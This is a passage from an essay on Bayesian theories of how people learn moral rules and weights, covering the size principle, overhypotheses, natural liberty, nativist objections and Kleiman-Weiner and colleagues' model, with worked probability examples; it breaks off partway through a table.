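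The size principle predicts this, but it can't explain how quickly participants reached their conclusion. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that they inferred an act-based rule from a single sample violation. In the garden, a single condemned act favours the act-based rule by 2 to 1 and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.67. For one example to raise that probability to 0.9, the consequence-based rule would have to cover nine times as many cases as the act-based one. More likely, participants expected an act-based rule before they saw any examples, and Ayars and Nichols suggest that they had learned to expect this from other rules.

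The commentary accepts that participants' caution made sense for arbitrary rules, and even for laws, but it also objects that moral rules should not be arbitrary in this way. People who understand a rule can ask what it is for and whether it serves that purpose. They can see that a law has a loophole, or that no plausible purpose of the right to vote applies to men but not to women. Someone who asked what the garden rule was for would probably say that it protected the group's food, and the group loses food when a goat eats a lettuce.

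A Bayesian learner can take purposes into account through the prior. If the newcomer thought the purpose of the garden rule made the consequence-based version twenty times as probable as the act-based one, four condemned acts would raise the probability of the act-based rule to only 0.44. But a rule's purpose can also favour a narrow scope. In May's account of the book, Nichols argues that act-based rules serve human aims better, partly because they are easier to follow and enforce. Gardeners can easily agree not to trample the lettuces, whereas a duty to prevent all damage would require them to look for slugs at night. The commentary is more persuasive about which rules people ought to adopt than about which rule the newcomer's group has, since that rule may well have loopholes.

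### Rules that bind only some groups

Since participants in these experiments may have expected act-based rules from the start, the results don't show that size itself made a difference. A better test keeps the examples the same and changes how much of the population the narrower rule covers. Partington and colleagues did this with rules that might apply to everyone or only to one group. They recruited 480 adults through Mechanical Turk and described to them an island with about a hundred inhabitants from two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 per cent of each people wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same people, and labelled each one "This is against the rule".

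Participants judged whether other individuals were breaking the rule, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group and a visitor of a third kind, called a Zorg. They then repeated the task with hats. Each participant saw one of four versions, in which the four offenders' group made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the population.

If the offenders' people make up 20 per cent of the island, a rule for that people alone covers a fifth of the ribbon-wearers. The evidence from each offender then favours the group-bound rule by 5 to 1, and the evidence from four favours it by 625 to 1. At 50 per cent, the ratio for four offenders is 16 to 1, as in the garden. The table compares the predictions of a Bayesian model that gives both rules equal priors with the share of adults' answers that extended the rule beyond the group in the video.

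| Offenders' people as a share of the population | Odds in favour of a group-bound rule | Model's probability that the rule binds everyone | Adults' answers applying it more widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | Under 0.01 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 0.06 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 0.29 | 48% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 71% |

The adults' answers changed with group size in the direction the principle predicts. An automatic tendency to tie rules to groups, which some psychologists propose, would not by itself produce this trend, because both peoples dressed alike in every version. When participants wrote the rule in their own words, the share who gave a rule for everyone was 30 per cent in the 20 per cent version and 78 per cent in the 100 per cent version.

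In every version, the adults applied the rule more broadly than the model did. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior in favour of rules that bind everyone. Without some such prior, a learner who follows the size principle would always choose the smallest rule that fits the examples. In the extreme case, that rule would forbid ribbons only to the four individuals in the video.

But no single prior reproduces all four results. With the percentages in the last column read as probabilities, the 20 per cent version requires a prior of about 240 to 1 in favour of a rule for everyone, the 50 per cent version requires 10 to 1, and the other two require roughly 2 to 1. People's answers changed with the size of the group, but much less than the model's did. Inattention may explain some of the gap. In the 20 per cent version, one answer in ten failed to apply the rule even to another ribbon-wearer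 from the offenders' own people. If people were guessing in those cases, guesses would also account for about ten of the 28 percentage points, which still leaves far more inclusive answers than the model predicts.

The later paper adds a study of 120 children aged five to eight, who saw the 20 and 80 per cent versions over video calls. Partington and colleagues scored an answer as fully group-bound if the child applied the rule only to the offenders' people. Among seven- and eight-year-olds, 33 per cent of usable answers were fully group-bound when the offenders came from the small minority, and 18 per cent when they came from the large majority. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both versions, with only 8 and 15 per cent of their answers fully group-bound. The children did better at putting the rule into words, with 45 per cent of the rules they stated being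 group-bound in the minority version and 31 per cent in the majority version.

Children overall applied the rule to the other people more often than the model predicted. They did so 52 per cent of the time in the minority version, where the model predicted under 1 per cent, and 55 per cent of the time in the majority version, where it predicted 29 per cent. Partington and colleagues argue that a deep-rooted tribal bias is not needed to explain why people acquire rules for particular groups, because learners may simply have been given evidence that fits such rules. The results support this argument for the island, where the youngest participants had the opposite bias.

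It is less clear whether the conclusion extends to morality, because wearing a ribbon harms nobody and the participants belonged to neither of the peoples described. The experiments also tested only one way a rule can be narrow. The island's rule limits who may wear a ribbon. Partington and colleagues cite an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers, a rule that instead limits whom people may steal from. Partington and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn differently when a rule concerns a victim as well as an agent.

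### Who chooses the examples

The models in both papers rely on the assumption that violations are drawn randomly and independently from the cases the true rule covers, which Partington and colleagues state explicitly. Lopez similarly assumes that the learner in the Dalmatian case expects examples to be random and representative. But many condemnations arise differently, when someone acts for their own reasons and a bystander then judges the act.

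Suppose a boy tramples the lettuces while chasing a ball. Call the probability that he does this t. It does not depend on whether the group's rule is act-based or consequence-based, since he was thinking about the ball. Once he has trampled them, both rules condemn him. If judges make no mistakes:

P(he tramples the lettuces and a bystander condemns him | act-based rule) = t × 1

P(he tramples the lettuces and a bystander condemns him | consequence-based rule) = t × 1

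The likelihood ratio is 1, and it is also 1 when somebody else pulls up the carrots. After four condemned acts, or four hundred, the newcomer's probability for the act-based rule is therefore still 0.5. She made this same assumption about promises, which is why she learned nothing about strangers from complaints about broken promises to friends.

Real condemnations come about in both ways. A parent who explains the garden rule with examples starts from the rule, so the size principle applies. It may even understate the evidence, because a parent who wanted to teach the consequence-based rule would be unlikely to give four examples and leave out the goat. But parents usually say "don't!" to a child who is already doing something, so the child has chosen the example, as did the child who heard that he should not have hit his brother.

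Gossip is different again. Suppose the newcomer was never in the garden and knows only what people complained about afterwards. The culprits acted without regard to the rule, but nobody told her about acts that drew no complaint. What reaches her is therefore a sample of the cases the rule covers, with each kind of case turning up in proportion to how often it happens:

P(the case is x | somebody complained, rule) = P(x) ÷ the total probability of all the cases the rule covers

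If all eight kinds of harm are equally common, four complaints about acts again favour the act-based rule by 16 to 1. An eyewitness who saw only those four incidents would have no reason to prefer either rule. The eyewitness and someone who heard the complaints can therefore know of the same condemnations and be right to draw different conclusions.

Participants in the experiments were more like children whose parent is explaining a rule, because the researchers had told them that there was a rule to find and had picked violations to show them. Their answers are good evidence about how people learn from someone who is demonstrating a rule, but weaker evidence about how children learn from being told off. Heyes (2019) argues more generally in *Is Morality a Gadget?* that models and laboratory experiments can show how people could learn morality, but that finding out how they do learn it also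 takes observation of children's everyday lives. To test the size principle this way, observers would have to record what children did and what adults let pass, because transcripts of what adults said to children leave out the acts that nobody mentioned.

### What one verdict of "permissible" can do

The newcomer can avoid the question of sampling by choosing a case herself. She asks a bystander about a man who stood by while a goat ate the lettuces, and the bystander says the man did nothing wrong. She assumes, as she did with promises, that a bystander lets conduct pass with probability 0.8 if no rule covers it and 0.1 if one does. The consequence-based rule covers the man's conduct and the act-based rule does not, so the bystander's answer is eight times as likely under the act-based rule. Her probability for that rule rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

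| Evidence | Ratio in favour of the act-based rule if condemned cases come at random from the rule | Ratio if people act first and others judge them afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One condemned act | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Four condemned acts | 16 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| "Permissible" for the man with the goat | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

Even when the size principle applies, this one verdict provides as much evidence as three condemned acts. Matching it takes more acts if the wide rule is only slightly larger than the narrow one. On the island where the offenders' people made up 80 per cent of the population, each violation favoured the group-bound rule by only 1.25 to 1, so it would take more than nine violations to match the verdict. If people act first and others judge them afterwards, no number of condemned acts will match it.

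Children seldom get such verdicts. Partington and colleagues note that children often learn whom a rule applies to without being told whom it leaves out, which is a large part of the size principle's appeal. But children do see adults stay silent, and this can serve as a weak verdict of "permissible". Suppose there is an even chance that the bystander noticed the goat, and that he is certain to be silent if he did not. The probability of his silence is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.90 under the act-based rule and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 under the consequence-based one. That favours the act-based rule by 1.6 to 1, and five such silences on separate occasions would raise the newcomer's probability for that rule from 0.5 to 0.92. A child could therefore learn that a rule covers only acts by noticing what adults ignore, even if she chose every act they condemned.

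However, May points out that people often do wrong by failing to act, or by causing harm that they could have foreseen but did not intend. They forget a birthday, for example, or never pay back a loan. Adults' complaints about these are evidence for wider rules, and a few complaints can outweigh many condemned acts. Suppose that, by the size principle, four condemned acts have raised the newcomer's probability for the act-based rule to 0.94. She then asks two bystanders about a woman who let the seedlings dry out, and both condemn the woman. As with promises, the probability of condemnation is 0.9 if a rule covers the case and 0.2 if none does, so each answer divides the odds in favour of the act-based rule by 4.5. The newcomer's probability for that rule falls to 0.78 after the first answer and 0.44 after the second.

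## Where candidate rules and their starting probabilities come from

In the garden, the newcomer compared an act-based rule with a consequence-based one and started by treating them as equally probable. Bayes' theorem only redistributes probability among candidates a learner already has, so both the rules and the even odds had to come from somewhere else. A rule she has never thought of gains no probability, however well it fits the verdicts, and a rule with a prior of zero stays at zero. Supporters of Bayesian accounts have to explain where the priors and the candidates come from. Their explanation of the priors is fairly good, but their explanation of the candidates is much less complete.

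### Learning what rules are usually like

A learner can get a prior from an overhypothesis, which is a general belief about rules that she has formed from earlier ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the term in 1955, with an example about bags of marbles. Someone who has looked into several bags and found that each contained marbles of only one colour can draw one marble from a new bag and guess the colour of the rest.

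Psychologists formalise this with hierarchical Bayesian models, in which the prior depends on a higher-level quantity that the learner also estimates from data. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) presents them as an influential account of where people's priors about causes come from. For moral rules, the higher-level quantity could be s, the share of a group's rules that are act-based. Suppose the newcomer has no idea what s is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She then learns ten of the group's rules, and nine turn out to be act-based. For any given s, the probability of nine act-based rules and one consequence-based rule, in the order she met them, is s^9 × (1 − s). To predict the eleventh rule, she averages s over all its possible values, giving more weight to values that make her evidence more probable:

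P(next rule is act-based) = ∫ s × s^9(1 − s) ds ÷ ∫ s^9(1 − s) ds = (1/132) ÷ (1/110) = 10/12 ≈ 0.83

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. In general, if k of the first n rules are act-based, the probability that the next one is act-based is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

A prior like this would explain why participants in the experiments by Nichols and colleagues settled on an act-based rule after a single violation. If the newcomer starts from a probability of 10/12, or odds of 5 to 1, one condemned act doubles her odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91. When she started from even odds, the same act raised the probability to only 0.67. The learned prior also helps when the size principle doesn't apply. The boy who tramples the lettuces while chasing a ball still gives her no evidence about the rule's scope, but she now stays at 0.83 instead of 0.5.

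She need not be certain about any of the ten earlier rules. Suppose she has seen only one condemned act for each, drawn at random from the cases the rule covers, and that each consequence-based version would cover twice as many cases as the act-based one. Each example on its own gives a probability of 0.67 that its rule is act-based. Considering all ten together raises that probability to 0.90 for each rule, and to 0.83 for a rule she has not yet met, because if consequence-based rules were common, some of the examples would probably have been omissions. Researchers call this effect the blessing of abstraction, and *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* cites it to help explain how people learn so much from so little data. Like the size principle, it works only if the examples are drawn from the cases the rules cover.

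There is good evidence that people learn overhypotheses about causes. In the two experiments in *Actively learning to learn causal relationships* (2022), participants worked out what set off a machine called a blicket detector. They readily carried general beliefs from one problem to the next, and a model in which people deliberately seek evidence for such beliefs fitted their choices better than models without this feature. Similarly, the newcomer has reason to ask early about the man who stood by while the goat ate the lettuces, because the answer bears on every rule she has yet to learn.

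### Changing what people expect of a new rule

Ayars and Nichols tested whether people also form overhypotheses about rules. In one study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, and then a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In another study, participants saw either one consequence-based rule or three, and those who saw three were more likely to expect another. In the last study, which used a subtler manipulation, some participants saw act-based laws and others saw strict-liability laws, which apply even to accidents. Those who saw the strict-liability laws were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

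The formula predicts the direction of the results in the first two studies, but the size of the effect should depend on how many rules a participant already knew. The table gives the predicted probability that the next rule is act-based for three imaginary participants.

| Rules learned in the experiment | Knew no rules before | Knew 10 rules, 9 of them act-based | Knew 100 rules, 90 of them act-based |
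|---|---|---|---|
| Three act-based | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One consequence-based | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Three consequence-based | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The difference Ayars and Nichols found suggests that participants treated the rules in the experiment as a separate group, as a traveller might treat the customs of a new country. Adults already know so many rules that three more should otherwise hardly affect what they expect. A hierarchical model can represent this grouping with a separate value of s for each setting and a further level for how much s varies between settings.

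Ayars and Nichols conclude only that people might acquire the usual bias towards act-based rules from experience. An innate bias could produce the same results, because a person born with the expectations of someone who had met ten rules, nine of them act-based, would make the same predictions as someone who had actually met them, and would revise those predictions in the same way. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to study children as they learn their first rules, or compare communities with different proportions of act-based rules.

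### Acts that no rule mentions

A learner also needs some expectation about acts she has never heard anyone condemn or permit, and a closure principle supplies one. The principle can be natural liberty, which allows any act that is not forbidden, or residual prohibition, which forbids any act that is not allowed. John Mikhail included natural liberty in his theory of innate moral grammar, but Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, argue that people can learn either principle, depending on the kind of rules they are taught.

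Their explanation is pedagogical sampling, the assumption that a teacher knows the rules and chooses the most informative things to say. Suppose a gardener tells the newcomer that she must not use the scythe or the ladder, and she wonders about the wheelbarrow. She estimates that if the wheelbarrow were also forbidden, the chance of his not mentioning it would be 0.1. If it is allowed, he would certainly leave it out of a list of prohibitions. His omission is therefore ten times as likely if the wheelbarrow is allowed, which raises the probability that it is allowed from 0.5 to 0.91. If he had instead told her that she may use the hoe and the rake, the same arithmetic would give a probability of 0.91 that the wheelbarrow is forbidden.

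Gaus and Nichols found this pattern more clearly in some experiments than in others. In the first, with 114 participants, those who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, but the answers of those who learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance. In a later experiment with 93 participants, the two kinds of training led to very different answers. A third group, which learned both a prohibition and a permission, answered more like the prohibition group. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) also found this leaning towards liberty, but it was weaker when the new act might cause harm. Participants apparently drew on what they already believed about harm as well as the rules they had just learned.

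Mikhail and Nichols disagree about how much of morality is innate, but they worked together on a replication, *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023). The researchers told 80 adults about a farm where mice follow a book of rules. Half read that mice were allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and half read that mice must not visit them. Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn. The average rating was 1.9 after permissions and 5.7 after prohibitions.

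Children aged four to six answered similarly, though less uniformly. After prohibitions, 25 of 35 said visiting the green barn was okay. After permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not, a result just short of statistical significance. Children and adults differed when they learned that mice had to visit the red and yellow barns. Adults leaned towards thinking the green barn was not forbidden, whereas 23 of 33 children said visiting it was not okay. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may be stricter about norms, or may confuse what one ought to do with what one can do. They had tested 103 of a planned 120 children when they reported these results.

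The adults in this replication read that the book had only two rules, so they knew they had the complete list, but children seldom have a complete list. If the newcomer had picked up her two prohibitions from occasional reprimands, she might have had only a 0.05 chance of hearing about a ban on the wheelbarrow if there was one. Not hearing of one would then raise the probability that the wheelbarrow is allowed from 0.5 to 0.51. Pedagogical sampling can explain what people infer from a lesson, but it gives a much weaker reason to infer natural liberty from everyday scolding.

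Gaus and Nichols also defend natural liberty on practical grounds. In an open society, new circumstances keep arising, and people can explore them more easily if they don't need a rule permitting each new thing they try. This is a reason to prefer such a morality, but it doesn't explain how a child comes to have it.

### The argument of *Rational Rules*

Nichols combines these results into a general reply to nativists, who hold that much of moral psychology is innate. In his account, the size principle explains why learners think a rule is act-based, overhypotheses explain why they expect the next rule to be act-based too, and pedagogical sampling explains natural liberty.

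May adds that learners use agreement and disagreement to decide whether a moral claim holds for everyone or only relative to some group. He gives the example of a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month and then hears people in films call it a summer month. She can make sense of both if the season depends on the hemisphere. Similarly, a child who finds that people disagree about marrying cousins may conclude that whether it is wrong depends on the group.

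Nichols concludes that the learning is domain-general, meaning that people use the same procedures for other subjects, so these features of morality need no special innate faculty. He also concludes that the parts of morality people learn this way have some rational basis, because the procedures are forms of rational inference. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees that there is no innate faculty specific to morality but denies that people are Bayesian learners.

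### Concepts the learner must already have

Nativists object that Nichols's account assumes much of what it should explain. To compare her two garden rules, the newcomer needs a concept of causing, so that she can distinguish causing damage from letting it happen. She needs a concept of intention to tell trampling from tripping, and a concept of an agent to see why the rule applies to the gardener but not to the goat. She also needs the concept of wrongness. Without these concepts, she could not state the candidate rules, so no verdict could raise their probability. If she could represent only that plants were damaged while somebody was nearby, the boy in the lettuces and the man watching the goat would be the same kind of case to her. When bystanders condemned one and excused the other, she could only attribute the difference to chance.

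In trolley cases, people in several cultures treat harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect. According to Mikhail's work on moral grammar, this requires them to represent an agent's ends, means and side effects, and to recognise basic wrongs such as battery. Mikhail thinks it implausible that children learn all this from instruction.

Nativist critics of *Rational Rules* add that ordinary children learn far more complicated rules than those in the experiments. Children's moral knowledge includes excuses and justifications such as self-defence, duress, provocation and honest mistake, as well as a duty to rescue and a ban on taking unreasonable risks. To decide whether a driver took an unreasonable risk, for example, an observer has to compare the driver's actions with the alternatives. The critics also point out that Nichols tries to show how children could learn rules from the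 evidence, not how they actually do. Nativists usually argue that such learning is improbable given what is known about children's development, so showing that it is possible does not refute them.

Nichols accepts that his theory presupposes the concepts. He offers it as a theory of only a key part of moral acquisition, which is how learners choose among rules they can already represent. This reply is reasonable for the concepts of agent, intention and cause. Children need these to understand why a cup fell or what somebody is reaching for, so even if the concepts were innate, it would not follow that morality was. A child who can already tell a means from a side effect still has to learn whether a given rule treats them differently, and the size principle can help with this.

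But the concept of wrongness has no such obvious use outside morality. A child might derive it from a broader idea of a rule, perhaps one learned from games. The experiments don't test this, because participants are told from the start that there is a rule and that certain acts break it.

The reply also doesn't explain why learners consider some combinations of concepts and not others. Suppose a child can represent twenty features of an act, such as whether it was intended and whether the victim was a friend. If a rule can require each feature, require its absence or ignore it, she can form 3^20 rules, or about 3.5 billion. One of them might be "breaking a promise on a Tuesday is wrong". If four randomly drawn violations all happened on Tuesdays, and people break promises equally often on every day of the week, the size principle would favour this rule over "breaking a promise is wrong" by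 7^4, or 2,401 to 1. Most people would still not take the Tuesday rule seriously, so they must give it a very low prior.

Someone who has learned many rules and found that none depended on the day of the week could get this low prior from an overhypothesis, but a child learning her first rule could not. Even after learning many rules, she would have to notice that weekdays, out of all the features she might have checked, had made no difference. The newcomer's estimate of s is limited in a similar way, because she could count act-based rules only once she had the idea of sorting rules that way.

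Some hierarchical models can learn to sort things into categories without labels. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes one that receives a list of items, such as "lung cancer", "ammonia" and "fever", and relations between them, but not each item's category. A similar model might learn to distinguish act-based from consequence-based rules using the verdicts on many cases. But the researchers supply the first model with the relation "causes", and causing is one of the concepts that nativists say a moral learner must already have.

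## Learning how much weight a judge gives to each consideration

Each rule the newcomer has considered either covers an act or leaves it out. Such rules aren't enough to predict verdicts when people's interests conflict. Suppose a man has seed left over in spring and can give it to his brother or to a stranger who would benefit more. The village has no rule against helping either of them. To predict what a bystander will think, the newcomer has to know how much weight the bystander gives to a brother's interests compared with a stranger's.

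Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, treat moral learning as inferring such weights. The weights differ between societies. Some regard favouring relatives as corruption, while others would think badly of a man who hired a stranger instead of his brother. Children therefore must learn their society's weights, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues think the inclination to give other people some weight may be universal.

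### From people's welfare to a verdict

The model starts with R(i), the welfare that person i gets from an outcome. Welfare can include knowledge or liberty as well as pleasure, but the model measures all of it on one scale. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. For somebody entirely selfish, it equals her own welfare:

U0(i) = R(i)

For somebody who also cares about others, it includes their utilities:

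U1(i) = (1 − γ) × U0(i) + γ × the sum, over every other person j, of α(i, j) × U0(j)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how much i cares about other people in general, and α(i, j) is the weight i gives to j in particular. The calculus is recursive because the formula can take U1 as its input instead of U0. The result then describes somebody who also cares about the people j cares about.

If every α were independent, a learner would have to start again with each new person. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead derive them from six principles, each based on a relationship: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (the two people help each other) and indirect reciprocity (both belong to a wider circle of cooperators). The weight on self fixes γ, which is one minus that weight. The others combine as follows:

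α(i, j) = φ(i, j) + the sum, over every principle p, of w(p) × f(p, i, j)

The function f is 1 if the relationship holds between i and j and 0 if it doesn't, and w(p) is the weight i gives to that principle. The term φ covers feelings that no principle explains, such as love for a particular friend.

A villager might give a weight of 0.4 to self, 0.3 to kin, 0.1 to in-group and 0.2 to all people. His brother, who lives in the village, then counts for 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, an unrelated villager for 0.3 and an unrelated outsider for 0.2. A nephew born in the village next year would also count for 0.6, so someone who knew the weights could predict how the villager would treat the child.

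To get from utilities to behaviour, the model makes the same assumption as inverse planning, that better options are more probable, and gives it an exact form. With EU for expected utility, the average utility of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

P(act) = exp(β × EU(act)) ÷ the sum, over every available act, of exp(β × EU(that act))

The slope β measures how consistently a person chooses the option with the highest utility. At 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to choose that option. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues apply the rule to judgements as well as decisions, so it also gives the probability that a judge approves of one option over another. With two options, the rule becomes the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × the difference in utility)).

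### Inferring a weight from one verdict

Suppose the seed would bring the brother 6 units of benefit and the stranger 10. The man gives it to his brother, and a judge approves. The newcomer wonders whether the judge thinks a man should count his kin equally with strangers or count them double. She sets the stranger's weight at 1, because only relative weights matter. Doubling every weight and halving the slope would give the same probabilities. With a slope of 0.5:

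P(approves | equal weight) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.5 × (6 − 10))) ≈ 0.12

P(approves | double weight) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.5 × (12 − 10))) ≈ 0.73

If she began by thinking the two weights equally probable:

P(double weight | approves) = 0.73 × 0.5 ÷ (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

The verdict is informative because the man gave up 4 units of total benefit to favour his brother. If the stranger had stood to gain only 3 units, a judge would have approved with probability 0.82 under equal weight and 0.99 under double weight. The newcomer's probability for double weight would then have risen only to 0.55.

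The judge's consistency also matters. With a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.5, his approval of the original choice would raise the probability of double weight only to 0.58. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, found the same effect in simulations where one program learned how altruistic another was from 24 of its choices. The correlation between the learners' late estimates and the truth ranged from 0.93 to 0.95 for the most consistent choosers, and from 0.80 to 0.84 for the most erratic.

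There is good evidence that people make inferences of this kind from very little information. *Rational inferences about social valuation* (Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, 2023) reports two studies with a total of 200 Americans. Participants saw an imaginary partner make two choices between money for himself and money for them, and then predicted five more. If a partner passes up $12 so that the participant can have $31, he must, errors aside, value each of the participant's dollars at 39 cents or more. That doesn't show whether he would pass up $27 so that the participant could have $30, which would require a value of at least 90 cents. Participants' predictions matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer. They were also angrier at partners whose choices implied a lower weight, even when the total payoffs were the same.

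Stanley and colleagues compared models of how people do this. In one experiment, 83 participants predicted the choices of four programmed characters, and in another, people predicted each other's choices. A Bayesian model with continuous weights fitted the predictions better than both non-Bayesian models and over 15,000 models that sorted people into types. This supports the idea that learners think of concern for others as a matter of degree.

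Both papers concern choices people make about their own money, though, and people may not act on the principles they accept. Stanley and colleagues found that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's, a ratio they might not defend as a moral principle.

### Exceptions that come from outweighing

People often state their priorities in words, as when a villager says "Family comes first!" Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a learner could take this as evidence that the villager gives kin more weight than the other principles. The learner still wouldn't know how much more. The table gives the probability that a judge approves of helping the brother, who always stands to gain 6 units, as the stranger's stake rises. The last column is for a judge who follows "family comes first" as a strict rule, with an assumed error rate of 5 per cent.

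| Stranger's benefit | Kin count equally | Kin count double | Family always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 20 | Under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

A judge who counts kin double usually puts family first, but not when the stranger would gain much more than 12 units. His exceptions for starving strangers or very small favours to brothers follow from this weight, not from a separate list, so someone who has learned the weight can predict exceptions she has never seen anybody make.

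She can also learn what kind of judge he is. Suppose she starts by giving each column a probability of one third. The judge approves of helping the brother gain 6 units when the stranger would have gained 10. The strict rule now has a probability of 0.53, and double weight has 0.41. Then he disapproves of helping the brother when the stranger would have gained 20. The strict rule falls to 0.05 and double weight rises to 0.81.

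The same method can soften a rule about acts. In an appendix, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add a term for such rules, which replaces the first formula with:

U0(i) = R(i) − δ × D(act)

D is how badly the act breaks a rule, and δ is how much i cares about that. Suppose a judge counts everyone's welfare equally and subtracts 5 for breaking a promise. A man misses a meeting to help an injured person, who gains 30 units, while his friend loses 2. The total is 30 − 2 − 5 = 23, so the judge almost certainly excuses him. If the man stayed away for something worth only 4 units to him, the total is −3, and the judge approves with probability 0.18. The newcomer now needs only to know how much the judge subtracts for breaking a promise and to estimate what was at stake, whereas with all-or-nothing rules she needed a candidate that already mentioned helping someone who is hurt.

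But weights can also produce exceptions that judges would reject. If staying away had been worth 20 units to the man, the calculation would excuse him, but many people would still condemn him. Giving less weight to a promise-breaker's own gains would fix this case, but a large enough gain would still outweigh the promise. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that they measure every moral good in a single currency, whereas people may treat some values as impossible to trade for others.

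### Learning about one person from the rest of the group

People who grow up together tend to share principles even though they love different individuals. Two villagers may both put kin first, but each puts his own kin first. The model therefore assumes that each person's weights vary around an average for his group:

weights of person i ~ Normal(average weights of i's group, spread within the group)

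After drawing the weights, the model rescales them to be positive and add up to one. The learner infers the group's average weights and each individual's weights together. This is a hierarchical model like the one for act-based rules, except that it describes a group by its average weights instead of the share of its rules that are act-based.

A simplified case shows how the newcomer can learn about one villager from another's judgement. Suppose she thinks villages come in two kinds. In clannish villages, nine people in ten count kin double and the tenth counts kin and strangers equally. In other villages the proportions are reversed. She starts out thinking that her village is equally likely to be either kind. When the first judge approves of giving the brother 6 units instead of the stranger 10, her probability that he counts kin double rises from 0.5 to 0.86, as before. Her probability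 that the village is clannish also rises, from 0.5 to 0.79. As a result, her probability that a second villager, from whom she has heard nothing, counts kin double rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

If the second villager then disapproves of the same choice, she lowers her probability that he counts kin double to 0.45. If she had known nothing about his neighbour, she would have lowered it to 0.23. Her estimate stays higher because she expects villagers to be alike, which is sensible when a single verdict could be a mistake.

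Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the full model on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups, each agent with one relative. A learner watched agents decide whether to give up some welfare so that another could gain more, or which of two others should benefit. It saw its own relatives and group far more often than outsiders. It quickly inferred its own group's weights but remained very unsure about the other group's. It also had to infer which agents had reciprocal relationships with each other, and it identified the circle of cooperators sooner than the scattered pairs of friends. The smallest set of observations they illustrate has 500, although they present this as learning from sparse data. The simulation also gave the learner the correct list of principles.

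### How learners change their own weights

A learner who has worked out other people's weights still needs some of her own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that she adjusts them to satisfy two preferences. The first, external alignment, is to have weights close to those of the people she values. She chooses new weights w to maximise:

U(external) = − the sum, over every person i, of α(L, i) × the sum, over every principle p, of (w(p) − w(i, p))²

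L is the learner, w(i, p) is the weight she thinks person i gives to principle p, and α(L, i) is the value she puts on person i, which she calculates from her current weights. Because the penalty is a squared difference, her best choice for each principle is the average of the weights she thinks people give it, with each person counted in proportion to how much she values them. If she values her mother at 1 and her uncle at 0.25, and thinks they give kin weights of 0.5 and 0.1, she adopts a weight of (1 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1) ÷ 1.25 = 0.42.

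The learner's new weights may lead her to value more people, whose weights then enter the average. For example, if a child is at first attached only to her mother and learns from her to care about the village, she will begin to learn from the villagers too. In the simulations, learners strongly attached to a caregiver ended up with nearly the same weights as the caregiver, while weakly attached learners moved towards their group's average.

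Averaging cannot produce a concern that nobody in the society has. For that, the model relies on the second preference, internal alignment, which is to have principles that fit one's feelings about particular people. The learner maximises:

U(internal) = − the sum, over every person i, of (α(L, i) − the sum, over every principle p, of w(p) × f(p, L, i))²

The bracket holds the difference between how much she values someone, feelings included, and how much she would value them on her principles alone. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.4 to in-group and 0.1 to all people, and knows four villagers and two outsiders. On her principles alone, she values each villager at 0.5 and each outsider at 0.1. She befriends one of the outsiders, with a φ of 0.5, and so values him at 0.6. The weights that best fit her feelings are then 0.15 for in-group and 0.35 for all people. With these weights, the villagers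 still get 0.5, but the outsider she has no feelings about gets 0.35 instead of 0.1. If she had known ten outsiders and befriended one, the weight on all people would have risen only to 0.15 in this step.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the principles he grew up with. They contrast loving a saint with loving a sinner. Someone who admires Martin Luther King can copy his impartial weights, but if Jim has no special virtue, Huck can't get impartial weights by copying him. Huck has to change his principles to include Jim. Not everyone responds to such a conflict by changing their principles, though. A father who disapproves of homosexuality and learns that his son is gay may widen his principles, make an exception for his son, love him less, or live with the inconsistency.

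To study moral change, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran the model over many generations, with each generation learning from the one before. Agents began by placing high weight on kin and in-group members. In each generation, some of them formed an attachment to someone other than their caregiver.

| Whom agents became attached to | Share forming an attachment in each generation | Effect on the society's weights |
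|---|---|---|
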